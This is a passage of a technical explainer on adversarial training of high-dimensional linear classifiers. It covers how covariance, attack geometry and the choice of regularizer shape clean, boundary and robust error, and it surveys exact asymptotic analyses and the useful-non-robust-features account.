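# Data covariance, attack norm and the choice of regularizer in high-dimensional adversarial training

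## What does adversarial training do to a linear classifier?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that its predictions stay accurate when someone deliberately tampers with the inputs. It alters each labelled training example in the most damaging way that a stated limit allows, and adjusts the model until it does well on the altered examples, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unaltered. Researchers developed it because small, carefully chosen changes to an input, often invisible to a person, can make an otherwise accurate model fail. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

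Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method practical. They traced the weakness to the nearly linear way that many models, including neural networks, respond to their inputs. A linear model adds up one contribution per feature, so tiny changes to every feature accumulate if each is in the harmful direction. If the weights on d features have average size a and each feature moves by ε, the total shifts by εad, which grows with d even when ε stays fixed. They used logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images, and 99% after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

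Linear models are also simple enough that theorists can calculate the errors that remain after adversarial training, whereas for deep networks they mostly have experiments. Data usually vary more in some directions than in others, and an attacker can often push further in some directions than in others. The calculations show how the fit between these two patterns determines which directions training protects and how much ordinary accuracy is lost. They also bear on the choice of regularizer, a penalty on the model's weights that practitioners add to the training loss.

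### The classifier and the attack

An input x is a list of d numbers, its features, and its label y is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector w. It computes the score wᵀx, the sum of each weight times its feature, and predicts the sign of the score. The margin, y·wᵀx, is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the score's distance from zero.

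Training chooses w to minimize the sum of g(y·wᵀx) over the examples, where g is a loss that never increases with the margin t = y·wᵀx, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). In much of the theory, a linear rule with teacher weights w⋆ generates the labels, so y is the sign of w⋆ᵀx, sometimes with noise. Training uses only the examples to produce learned weights ŵ, which theorists can then compare with w⋆.

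The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the attack budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, so the attacker can change every feature by ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a larger change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. Both belong to the family of ℓp norms, (Σ|δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

### How the worst perturbation becomes a norm of the weights

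Adversarial training minimises, over w, the sum over examples of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(y·wᵀ(x + δ)).

The adversarial training objective is awkward as written because it nests a maximisation inside a minimisation, with a separate perturbation for every example. For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution, which *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) derives in a few lines.

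The attacked margin splits into y·wᵀx, which the attacker cannot influence, and y·wᵀδ, which the attacker controls. Since g never increases with the margin, the largest loss occurs where the margin is smallest, so the attacker's task is to make y·wᵀδ as negative as the budget permits. The label is no obstacle, because if δ is an allowed perturbation then so is −δ. What remains is to find how much a perturbation of size one can change the score. That quantity is the dual norm of w:

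‖w‖_dual = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of wᵀδ.

A budget of ε changes the score by at most ε times as much. The worst-case loss is therefore

g(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖_dual),

and the inner maximisation has disappeared.

In an ℓ∞ attack, each feature can change the score by at most ε|wⱼ|. For y = +1, the attacker reaches all of these maxima at once by moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. In an ℓ2 attack, the attacker lowers the score most by moving x directly against w, and the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gives the two perturbations as −ε·y·sign(w) and −ε·y·w/‖w‖₂. In general, by Hölder's inequality, the dual norm for an ℓp attack is the ℓp⋆ norm, where 1/p + 1/p⋆ = 1.

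For a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4), an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers every margin by (3 + 4)ε = 7ε, and an ℓ2 attack lowers it by √(9 + 16)·ε = 5ε. The input x = (2, 1) with label +1 has score 10. With ε = 1, the ℓ∞ attack moves it to (1, 0), where the score is 3, and the ℓ2 attack moves it to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 5. With ε = 1.5, the ℓ∞ attack flips the prediction, with a score of −0.5, while the ℓ2 attack leaves a score of 2.5. Weights of (5, 0), which have the same Euclidean length as w, would lose 5ε under either attack. Spreading weights of fixed Euclidean length over more features therefore doesn't change the margin lost to an ℓ2 attack, but it increases the margin lost to an ℓ∞ attack. This increase can be large in high dimension, because a vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over d features has ℓ1 norm √d and so loses √d·ε. Taheri and colleagues divide the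 size of the ℓ∞ attack by √d because the attack would otherwise overwhelm the data as d grew.

The subtracted term ε‖w‖_dual does not depend on x, so every example loses the same amount of margin, and the attacker applies the same perturbation to every example, with its sign set by the label. If g is convex, the training problem is also convex in w, because a non-increasing convex function of the concave quantity y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖_dual is convex. The min-max problem is then an ordinary minimisation without bad local minima, and the exact analyses rely on this.

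The term looks like a penalty on the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues compared it with one. For logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack, they found that the ℓ1 norm of the weights appears inside the loss, whereas an ℓ1 regularizer adds it to the loss. The slope of the logistic loss is −0.5 at a margin of zero but only about −0.007 at a margin of 5, so an example that keeps a large margin under attack does almost nothing to shrink the norm, while a regularizer penalizes the norm however large the margins are. On a neural network trained on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set. They also noted that the subtracted term worsens the fit of a model that already fits its data poorly.

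### Clean error, boundary error and robust error

After training, the classifier meets new inputs and perhaps an attacker whose budget differs from the one assumed in training. Write ε_t for the training budget and ε_g for the budget at test time. The argument about the worst perturbation applies again. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, show that an allowed perturbation can flip the prediction at x exactly when

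ε_g‖ŵ‖_dual ≥ |ŵᵀx|.

Test inputs therefore fall into groups by margin. Those with a negative margin are wrong without any attack, and their share is the clean error. Those with a positive margin of at most ε_g‖ŵ‖_dual are right until the attacker intervenes, and their share is the boundary error. The rest are safe. The robust error, the share that the classifier gets wrong under the worst attack, is the sum:

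robust error = clean error + boundary error.

With ŵ = (3, 4) and ε_g = 1, an ℓ∞ attack can reduce the margin by 7, so an input with margin 6 counts towards the boundary error. An ℓ2 attack can reduce it by only 5, which leaves the same input correctly classified. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, base their analysis on splitting adversarial error into ordinary classification error and boundary error, because the two can move in opposite directions.

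Robust error compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the label of the original one, even if the perturbation moves the input across the teacher's boundary. On noiseless data, a classifier that reproduces the teacher exactly has no clean error but still has some boundary error, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro propose a stricter definition that counts only perturbations that leave the teacher's score w⋆ᵀx unchanged, under which this classifier has no boundary error. The other exact analyses use the standard definition, so they report some robust error that no linear rule could avoid.

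### Why scale matters in regression and not in classification

The clean, boundary and robust errors depend only on the direction of ŵ. Multiplying ŵ by ten multiplies every score and ‖ŵ‖_dual by ten, so no score changes sign and attacks can succeed on exactly the same inputs as before. The weights (3, 4) and (30, 40) therefore have the same three errors.

Regression is different because the score itself is the prediction. An ℓ2 attack can place it anywhere between wᵀx − ε‖w‖₂ and wᵀx + ε‖w‖₂, as Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, points out, and under squared error the attacker picks whichever end lies further from the true value. An error of e becomes |e| + ε‖w‖₂. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, average the square of this over Gaussian inputs with noise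 variance σ². Up to an overall factor 1/d, the adversarial risk is

s² + ε²‖ŵ‖₂² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖ŵ‖₂·s, with s² = σ² + ‖ŵ − w⋆‖₂².

Here s² is the error without an attack. Shrinking ŵ reduces the terms that contain ε but pulls ŵ away from w⋆ and raises s. Even with unlimited data, the best compromises between clean and attacked error are shrunken copies of the teacher, w⋆/(1 + γ) for some positive γ. All these copies define the same classifier, so the conflict that Javanmard and colleagues found in regression has no direct counterpart under a sign rule. If accuracy and robustness do conflict in classification, the cause must be the direction of the weights.

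The scale of w still matters during training because the loss g depends on it. Suppose some w gives every training example a margin above ε_t‖w‖_dual. Scaling up that w without bound then drives a loss such as the logistic towards zero, so no finite solution exists. Taheri and colleagues call this case robust separability. A regularizer removes the problem by penalizing large weights.

### Covariance and the shape of the attack

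Real features have different variances and are correlated. The data covariance Σx is the d × d matrix with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. Most of the exact analyses assume that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σx, so the score ŵᵀx is also Gaussian, with variance ŵᵀΣxŵ. If Σx is the identity matrix, the data are isotropic, meaning that their variance is the same in every direction.

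Attacks can have a shape as well. An ℓp norm treats all features alike, which makes little sense when, say, one sensor is easy to tamper with and another is not. Tanner and colleagues use Mahalanobis norms instead, that is, norms of the form √(δᵀMδ) for a positive definite matrix M. Let the attack matrix Σa describe the test-time attacker, who may use any δ with

δᵀΣa⁻¹δ ≤ ε_g².

The allowed perturbations fill an ellipsoid. Along an eigenvector of Σa with eigenvalue s, the attacker can move an input by up to ε_g√s, so a large eigenvalue marks a direction in which inputs can be moved far. To find the dual norm, write δ = Σa^(1/2)u, where u is an ordinary vector of length at most ε_g. Then wᵀδ is the inner product of Σa^(1/2)w with u, which is largest when u points along Σa^(1/2)w, and the maximum is ε_g√(wᵀΣaw). The dual norm is therefore

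‖w‖_dual = √(wᵀΣaw).

The constraint contains the inverse of the attack matrix, but the dual norm contains the matrix itself. For w = (3, 4) and a diagonal attack matrix with entries 4 and 1, the attacker can move the first feature twice as far as the second, and the margin falls by √(4·9 + 16)·ε_g ≈ 7.2ε_g.

Training needs a guess about the attacker, and the guess may be wrong or deliberately different. The defence matrix Σt and the budget ε_t play the same roles in the training loss as Σa and ε_g play at test time:

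Σᵢ g(yᵢ·wᵀxᵢ − ε_t√(wᵀΣtw)) + λ·r(w),

where r is the regularizer and λ its strength. Since doubling the budget has the same effect as multiplying the matrix by four, Tanner and colleagues normalise their matrices, so that the budget carries the strength of the attack and the matrix only its geometry.

The share of inputs within the attacker's reach depends on the ratio between how far the attacker can shift the score ŵᵀx and how widely the score varies on its own. An input is within reach when |ŵᵀx| is at most ε_g√(ŵᵀΣaŵ), and the typical size of ŵᵀx is √(ŵᵀΣxŵ). For example, with ŵ = (3, 4), an isotropic attack and ε_g = 0.5, about 38% of inputs are within reach if the data are isotropic with unit variances, including some that are already misclassified. If the first feature instead has a variance of 4, the share drops to about 27%, although the classifier and the attack are unchanged.

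Papers differ in how they use the matrix to constrain the attack. Tanner and colleagues constrain δ by the inverse matrix, as above. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) defines the norm by the matrix itself, so the attacker can perturb the input only slightly in directions with large eigenvalues.

| Convention | Constraint on δ | Dual norm of w | Large eigenvalue means |
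|---|---|---|---|
| Tanner and colleagues | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε² | √(wᵀΣw) | inputs move far |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | δᵀΣδ ≤ ε² | √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) | inputs barely move |

So "the dual" refers to the matrix in one paper and its inverse in the other. When Vilucchio and colleagues recommend a regularizer built from the inverse of their perturbation matrix, they mean the one built from Σa in the convention defined above. In the example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal, using the wrong matrix gives a loss of about 4.3ε_g instead of 7.2ε_g and assigns the greater exposure to the wrong feature. In their theorem on the limiting errors, however, Vilucchio and colleagues measure the learned weights by the matrix rather than its inverse, which fits the convention of Tanner and colleagues but not the definition given a few lines earlier.

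### The regularizer and the sample ratio

The two families of regularizer in this literature are ‖w‖_r^r, the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power r, and wᵀΣ_w w, where the matrix Σ_w sets how strongly each direction is penalised. The first with r = 2 and the second with Σ_w equal to the identity are both the usual ridge penalty. The first with r = 1 favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero. A natural candidate is the same dual norm that the attack brings into the loss.

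How much the choice of regularizer matters depends on the amount of data per feature. The sample ratio is α = n/d, for n training examples and d features. A thousand images of 784 pixels each give α ≈ 1.3. When α is small, many weight vectors fit the examples about equally well, and the regularizer strongly affects which one training returns. Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow, which sends α to infinity and hides most of the regularizer's effect. The exact analyses use the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while α stays fixed. Random fluctuations average out in this limit, and the errors converge to values determined by a small set of equations.

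### How the exact results developed

In February 2020, Javanmard and colleagues gave the first exact analysis in this limit, for linear regression with isotropic Gaussian data and ℓ2 attacks. They found that adversarial training lowers the clean error when there are fewer examples than features, and raises it once data are plentiful.

Two independent analyses of classification followed later that year. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi studied Gaussian mixtures, where each class forms its own cloud of points, with general covariance and any ℓp attack. They found the value of α below which the data are robustly separable, and showed that on separable data, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged for ℓ2 attacks but lowers it for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Taheri and colleagues studied both mixtures and labels from a teacher, with correlated features and general ℓq attacks. They added a ridge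 penalty, which let them study the case of few examples and many features.

In both papers the attack treated all features alike. Tanner and colleagues allowed any positive definite attack and defence matrices, but kept the ridge penalty. Vilucchio and colleagues then considered other regularizers. They solved the case of ℓp attacks with a penalty ‖w‖_r^r on isotropic data, and the case of Mahalanobis attacks with a penalty wᵀΣww on correlated data, provided that all the matrices share the same eigenvectors.

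All of these results describe the final weights. In July 2026 Sabelli described exactly how the weights change during ℓ2 adversarial training on correlated data, when stochastic gradient descent uses a fresh example at every step. In adversarial least-squares regression, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the optimum, whereas in ordinary least squares without noise, one does.

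## What makes a feature useful, robust, or both?

A trained classifier's clean error and boundary error depend on how much each part of the input reveals about the label, and on how much of that information an attacker can destroy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed sorting features by these two properties. They argued that attacks succeed because models rely on patterns that predict the label on new data as well as on training data, but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Earlier work had tended to treat adversarial examples as a side effect of high dimension or of chance patterns in the training sample.

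In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It could be the brightness of one pixel or a measure of how furry an animal looks. Two averages describe it:

usefulness = E[y·f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)].

A feature's correlation with the label is the average of y·f(x), where y is the label and f(x) is the feature's value. Its attacked average is what remains of that correlation after the worst allowed perturbation of every input. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation but a negative attacked average. For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.6 and the attacker can always shift f by 1 toward the wrong class, the attacked average is −0.4, so the feature is now correlated with the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage such a feature, because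 its loss depends only on unperturbed inputs.

### Evidence from images

To test whether real images contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could help a network predict the labels. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and picked a random target class for each. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. A person might see a dog in an image labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

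Some of this accuracy could have come from robust features, if the perturbations had also nudged those slightly towards the target. In a second version, the true class therefore determined the target, so that all dogs, for example, were relabelled "cat". A network that relied on robust features would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on the original test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, which is hard to explain without useful, non-robust features.

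Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image so that it kept the features this network used, while everything else came from an unrelated image. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. So a classifier's vulnerability to attacks depends on the training data as well as on the training method.

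*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on medical images and reached the conclusion in its title. Some adversarial examples don't fit this account, however. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights and don't directly use any predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes and conceded that their definition is loose, because adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust.

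### A mismatch between two metrics

Ilyas and colleagues then studied a problem simple enough to solve, in which the two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The model estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It therefore measures distance in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker's limit is in Euclidean length. A step of length 0.2 is 0.1 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 0.4 standard deviations where it is 0.5.

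Their first theorem gives the increase in the model's loss when the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation. Up to a constant factor, it is

Σⱼ [(Csⱼ/(Csⱼ − 1))² − 1],

where the sⱼ are the variances along the eigenvectors of Σ and C is large enough that every Csⱼ exceeds 1. With C = 2, two directions of variance 1 give a total of 6. Variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same sum, give about 36, and 35 of that comes from the direction with the smaller variance. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all directions vary equally, so that the data's metric and the attacker's agree up to scale.

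A second theorem shows that adversarial training in this model leaves the estimated means unchanged, but for small budgets it changes each variance s to s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4), where c grows with the budget. Suppose the class means differ equally along two directions with variances 1.4 and 0.6. The ordinary classifier gives the low-variance direction 2.33 times the weight of the other. Adversarial training with c = 0.1 reduces this ratio to 2.02, which moves the model's metric towards the attacker's.

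The first formula does not include the class means. A low-variance direction adds just as much to the loss even if the two classes do not differ along it, so the theorem covers exposure to attack but not usefulness. The linear theory of Tanner and colleagues includes both.

### Usefulness and robustness of a linear rule

Tanner and colleagues apply the two averages to a single feature, the teacher's own score. They divide scores by √d to keep them at a moderate size as the number of features grows, so the score is z = w⋆ᵀx/√d. For Gaussian inputs, z is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

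ρ = w⋆ᵀΣxw⋆/d,

the signal variance. The label is the sign of z + τξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and τ sets its strength. The usefulness U is the average of y·z, and the robustness R is the average of its lowest value under attack.

To calculate U, write s = z + τξ, so that y is the sign of s and s has variance ρ + τ². Since z and s are jointly Gaussian, the average of z for a given s is s·ρ/(ρ + τ²). Multiplying by the sign of s turns s into |s|, whose average is √(2/π)·√(ρ + τ²). Therefore

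U = √(2/π)·ρ/√(ρ + τ²).

For R, the attacker lowers y·z by as much as the budget allows. By the dual-norm argument, this is the same amount for every input:

R = U − ε_g√(w⋆ᵀΣaw⋆/d).

Label noise lowers U but leaves the subtracted term unchanged, so the subtracted term is a larger fraction of U when labels are noisy. If the subtracted term exceeds U, R is negative and the teacher's score is itself a useful, non-robust feature.

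Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Tanner and colleagues do not rescale the feature to variance one. If the teacher weights double and there is no noise, both U and R double, although the teacher's decisions and the attacker's chances do not change. The ratio R/U is therefore a better guide than R alone to how well a feature withstands attack.

### The Block Feature Model

General covariance matrices have too many entries to vary one at a time. Tanner and colleagues therefore introduced the Block Feature Model, which divides the features into k blocks, with all features in a block sharing four parameters.

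| Parameter of block ℓ | What it controls |
|---|---|
| ψ_ℓ, entry of the data covariance Σx | variance of each feature |
| t_ℓ, variance of the teacher weights | how strongly the labels depend on the block |
| Υ_ℓ, entry of the attack matrix Σa | how far the test-time attacker can move each feature |
| Δ_ℓ, entry of the defence matrix Σt | how far training assumes an attacker can move it |

The table follows the paper's equations, in which Δ is the defence and Υ is the sensitivity to attack. Tanner and colleagues swap the two descriptions in their prose. Δ appears in neither U nor R, and affects only what training does with the features.

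The Strong Weak Feature Model is the case with two blocks, which hold fixed fractions φ₁ and φ₂ of the features. At the other extreme, each feature can be its own block, with variances that fall off as a power of ℓ, much as they do in natural images.

If block ℓ holds a fraction φ_ℓ of the features, it contributes φ_ℓψ_ℓt_ℓ to the signal variance ρ. The same calculation as before, restricted to one block's part of the score, gives

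U_ℓ = √(2/π)·φ_ℓψ_ℓt_ℓ/√(ρ + τ²) and R_ℓ = U_ℓ − ε_g√(φ_ℓΥ_ℓt_ℓ).

For blocks of equal size, usefulness is proportional to ψt, the variance times the squared size of the teacher weights. A feature that hardly varies can therefore be as useful as one that varies a lot, if its teacher weights are large enough. Exposure depends on the ratio of the attack eigenvalue to the data variance, Υ/ψ. The block's part of the score has standard deviation √(φψt), and the attacker can shift it by ε_g√(φΥt), which is ε_g√(Υ/ψ) standard deviations because the teacher weights and the block size cancel.

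Neither ψt nor Υ/ψ depends on the units of measurement. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both ψ and Υ by 10,000 and divides t by the same factor. Researchers often set Υ to 1 for every feature. This is a substantive assumption about the attacker, because its meaning changes with the units. Ilyas and colleagues made a related point when they described robustness as relative to a notion of similarity that people choose.

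In an example with two blocks of equal size, the variances ψ are 4 and 0.25, and t is 1 and 16. There is no label noise, Υ is 1 in both blocks, and ε_g = 0.2. The product ψt is 4 in each block, so they are equally useful, with U₁ = U₂ ≈ 0.80. But the attacker can shift the first block's part of the score by 0.1 standard deviations and the second's by 0.4, so the robustness is about 0.66 for the first block and 0.23 for the second. If ε_g rises to 0.3, the second block's robustness drops to about −0.05, making it useful and non-robust in the original sense.

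At ε_g = 0.2, the whole score has a robustness of about 1.01, more than the two blocks' combined 0.89. The combined value is lower because each block's value assumes that the attacker uses the entire budget on that block, which an attacker cannot do for both blocks at once.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a study of neural networks, uses synthetic data in which robust features have high amplitude and non-robust features have low amplitude and are more numerous. Amplitude plays much the same role there as variance does in the block model.

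### Four combinations in a single block

Tanner and colleagues tested the effect of the two properties using a single block of features with equal variance, under a uniform attack with ε_g = 0.2. They combined low and high robustness with low and high usefulness, and varied the training budget. They used the logistic loss with a weak ridge penalty (λ = 0.001) and slightly noisy labels (τ = 0.05). Simulations with d = 1000, averaged over 20 runs, agreed well with the theoretical curves.

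Each error plateaus as the sample ratio α grows. Tanner and colleagues found that the clean error's plateau depends mainly on usefulness and the boundary error's mainly on robustness. The sizes of these effects follow from their formulas, because with one block and plentiful data the learned weights end up parallel to the teacher weights. Three of the cases below use the paper's values of ψ and t. The case with low robustness and high usefulness uses t = 8, which matches the usefulness of the last case.

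| Robustness, usefulness | ψ | t | U | R | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.6% | 20.7% |
| Low, high | 0.5 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| High, low | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| High, high | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.8% | 10.5% |

The remaining clean error comes from label noise, which mostly flips labels where the teacher's score is close to zero. Greater usefulness spreads the scores out, so fewer inputs have scores near zero. The boundary error depends on how many inputs the attacker can push across the decision boundary. The attacker can shift the score by 0.28 standard deviations when the variance is 0.5, but by only 0.14 when it is 2.

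Robust error, the sum of clean error and boundary error, is about 22% at low robustness and 11% at high robustness, whatever the usefulness. Almost all the inputs with flipped labels lie so close to the boundary that the attacker could have changed the prediction anyway, so greater usefulness moves them from clean error to boundary error and barely changes the total. R alone can be misleading. In the table, it is higher for low robustness with high usefulness (1.03) than for high robustness with low usefulness (0.66), even though the boundary error is more than twice as large in the first case. The ratio R/U ranks the two cases correctly, at about 65% and 82% respectively.

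The training budget made less and less difference as α grew. It can have a lasting effect in this model only if the data have more than one kind of feature.

### Two bounds on the errors

Tanner and colleagues also derived two bounds that hold for more general data. One is a lower bound on the clean error, equal to the error that label noise would cause even for a classifier identical to the teacher, so it is zero without noise. This bound falls as usefulness rises relative to the typical size of the teacher's score.

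The other is an upper bound on the boundary error, and it depends on both exposure and usefulness. It takes the direction in which the attacker's reach is largest relative to the spread of the data, and treats the whole score as if it were that exposed. It also assumes that the learned weights are parallel to the teacher's. At a given exposure, parallel weights give the largest boundary error, because more of the inputs near the boundary are classified correctly before the attack and can therefore be made wrong by it.

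Tanner and colleagues say this ceiling falls as robustness rises. That is true in a single block if usefulness stays fixed, but less clear when features differ. R weights each direction in proportion to its squared teacher weight, whereas the ceiling depends on the most exposed direction, even if its teacher weight is close to zero. One fragile, nearly irrelevant feature can therefore raise the ceiling a lot while barely changing R.

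### Looking for robust features in real data

Real datasets have no known teacher weights, so Tanner and colleagues used the learned weights for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains clothing images. They split the images into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. They then scored each component by its total contribution to the training margins, minus a term for the attack, and counted components above a cutoff as robust.

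This is weaker evidence than the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoffs by hand so that the components they labelled non-robust would account for much of the boundary error. Also, the attack term in their formula depends on the whole weight vector, so it is the same for every component. The ranking therefore depends only on how much each component contributes to the margins, which is closer to usefulness than to robustness.

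## How can the errors be computed exactly?

A linear classifier with 1,000 features has 1,000 learned weights, which differ for every training set. But its errors depend on only three combinations of those weights, and in the proportional limit these combinations take the same values for almost every training set. Tanner et al. and Vilucchio et al. derived equations that give these values without training a classifier.

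### From d weights to a few numbers

Take a test input x that played no part in training. Its teacher score is z = w⋆ᵀx/√d and its learned score is s = ŵᵀx/√d. Because x is Gaussian and ŵ does not depend on it, the two scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, however large d is. The variance of z is the signal variance ρ. The covariance of the two scores and the variance of s are

m = w⋆ᵀΣxŵ/d and q = ŵᵀΣxŵ/d.

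Two more numbers measure the learned weights in the geometry of the training attack and of the test attack:

P = ŵᵀΣtŵ/d and A = ŵᵀΣaŵ/d.

The training attack lowers every margin by ε_t√P, and the test attack lowers it by ε_g√A. The summary statistics are m, q, P and A. P matters only during training, so the test errors depend on m, q and A.

The label is the sign of z + τξ, where τξ is the label noise. Its correlation with the learned score is c = m/√((ρ+τ²)q). Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π, so

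clean error = (1/π)·arccos(m/√((ρ+τ²)q)).

For the boundary error, let ν be the distance of the learned score from zero, in standard deviations. The attacker can reach every input with ν up to ε_g√(A/q). An input counts only if the prediction was right before the attack, which at distance ν has probability Φ(cν/√(1−c²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With φ for the Gaussian density, and a factor 2 for the two sides of the boundary,

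boundary error = 2 ∫ φ(ν)·Φ(cν/√(1−c²)) dν, from ν = 0 to ε_g√(A/q).

The formulas contain the attacker and the classifier only through the correlation c and the reach ε_g√(A/q).

| Correlation c | Reach | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 7.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 14.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 14.4% | 20.3% | 34.7% |

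At a fixed reach, better alignment with the teacher lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error. (A remark in Vilucchio and colleagues has both directions reversed, but their formulas agree with the ones here.) The two errors compete, as Tanner and colleagues say, but at a fixed reach their sum, the robust error, always falls as c rises. This is because an input is classified correctly under attack only if its score has the right sign and lies beyond the attacker's reach, and better alignment makes that more likely. So accuracy and robustness conflict only if turning ŵ towards w⋆ also increases A/q.

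All of this holds at any d, but predicting m, q, P and A from the set-up alone requires the high-dimensional limit.

### The penalty that a training attack adds

With scores divided by √d, and with a quadratic regularizer, training minimises

Σᵢ g(yᵢwᵀxᵢ/√d − ε_t√(wᵀΣtw/d)) + (λ/2)·wᵀΣww.

Let hᵢ be minus the slope of the loss at the attacked margin of example i. This is the example's pull on the weights. For the logistic loss it lies between 0 and 1. Setting the gradient to zero and collecting terms gives

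(λΣw + P̂Σt)ŵ = Σᵢ hᵢyᵢxᵢ/√d, with P̂ = (α·ε_t/√P) × (average of hᵢ).

This step does not require Gaussian data or a large d. The same equation describes training without an attacker, but with every margin lowered by the constant ε_t√P and an additional quadratic penalty on the weights, (P̂/2)·wᵀΣtw, where Σt is the defence matrix.

Unlike λ, which the practitioner chooses, P̂ is determined by the data. With α = 2, ε_t = 0.3, P = 1 and an average pull of 0.2, P̂ is 0.12. With easier data and an average pull of 0.05 at the same P, it would be 0.03. The penalty is strong when, under attack, many training examples lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and weak when almost all of them keep a large margin.

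### The self-consistent equations

The equation for ŵ is circular, since the pulls on its right-hand side depend on ŵ. In the proportional limit, the way out is a statistical description of the learned weights. For the purpose of computing m, q, P and A, they behave like

ŵ = Λ⁻¹(m̂Σxw⋆ + √q̂·Σx^(1/2)ξ), with Λ = λΣw + V̂Σx + P̂Σt,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. The first term in the bracket is signal, which points along the teacher weights after multiplication by the data covariance. The second is noise from the finite training set. The matrix Λ then shrinks some directions more than others. It contains the regularizer chosen by the practitioner, the penalty from the training attack, and a term V̂Σx that comes from the curvature of the loss.

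That leaves eight unknown numbers: m, q, P and V (explained below), and four with hats. They satisfy eight equations, which fall into two halves.

One half depends on the covariance, the attack and the regularizer. Inserting the description of ŵ into the definitions gives the summary statistics as traces, that is, sums of diagonal entries. With H = m̂²Σxw⋆w⋆ᵀΣx + q̂Σx,

m = m̂·tr(Σxw⋆w⋆ᵀΣxΛ⁻¹)/d

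q = tr(HΣxΛ⁻²)/d

P = tr(HΣtΛ⁻²)/d

V = tr(ΣxΛ⁻¹)/d.

The test attack has no influence on training, so A is not among the unknowns. It follows afterwards from A = tr(HΣaΛ⁻²)/d.

The other half depends on the loss and the labels. Consider one training example, and let ω be the score that it would get from weights trained on all the other examples. For those weights it is a fresh input, so ω is Gaussian with variance q. Including the example in training moves its score from ω to the value ω′ that minimises

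(ω′ − ω)²/(2V) + g(yω′ − ε_t√P).

The map from ω to ω′ is a proximal operator. V sets how far a single training example can move its own score. When V is small, the score on a training example is nearly the same as on a new one, but a large V lets training fit the example whether or not the fit carries over to new data.

Write f = (ω′ − ω)/V, which equals the example's pull times its label. With E for the average over the scores z and ω and the label y, the four equations are

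m̂ = α·E[f·(z − mω/q)]/(ρ − m²/q)

q̂ = α·E[f²]

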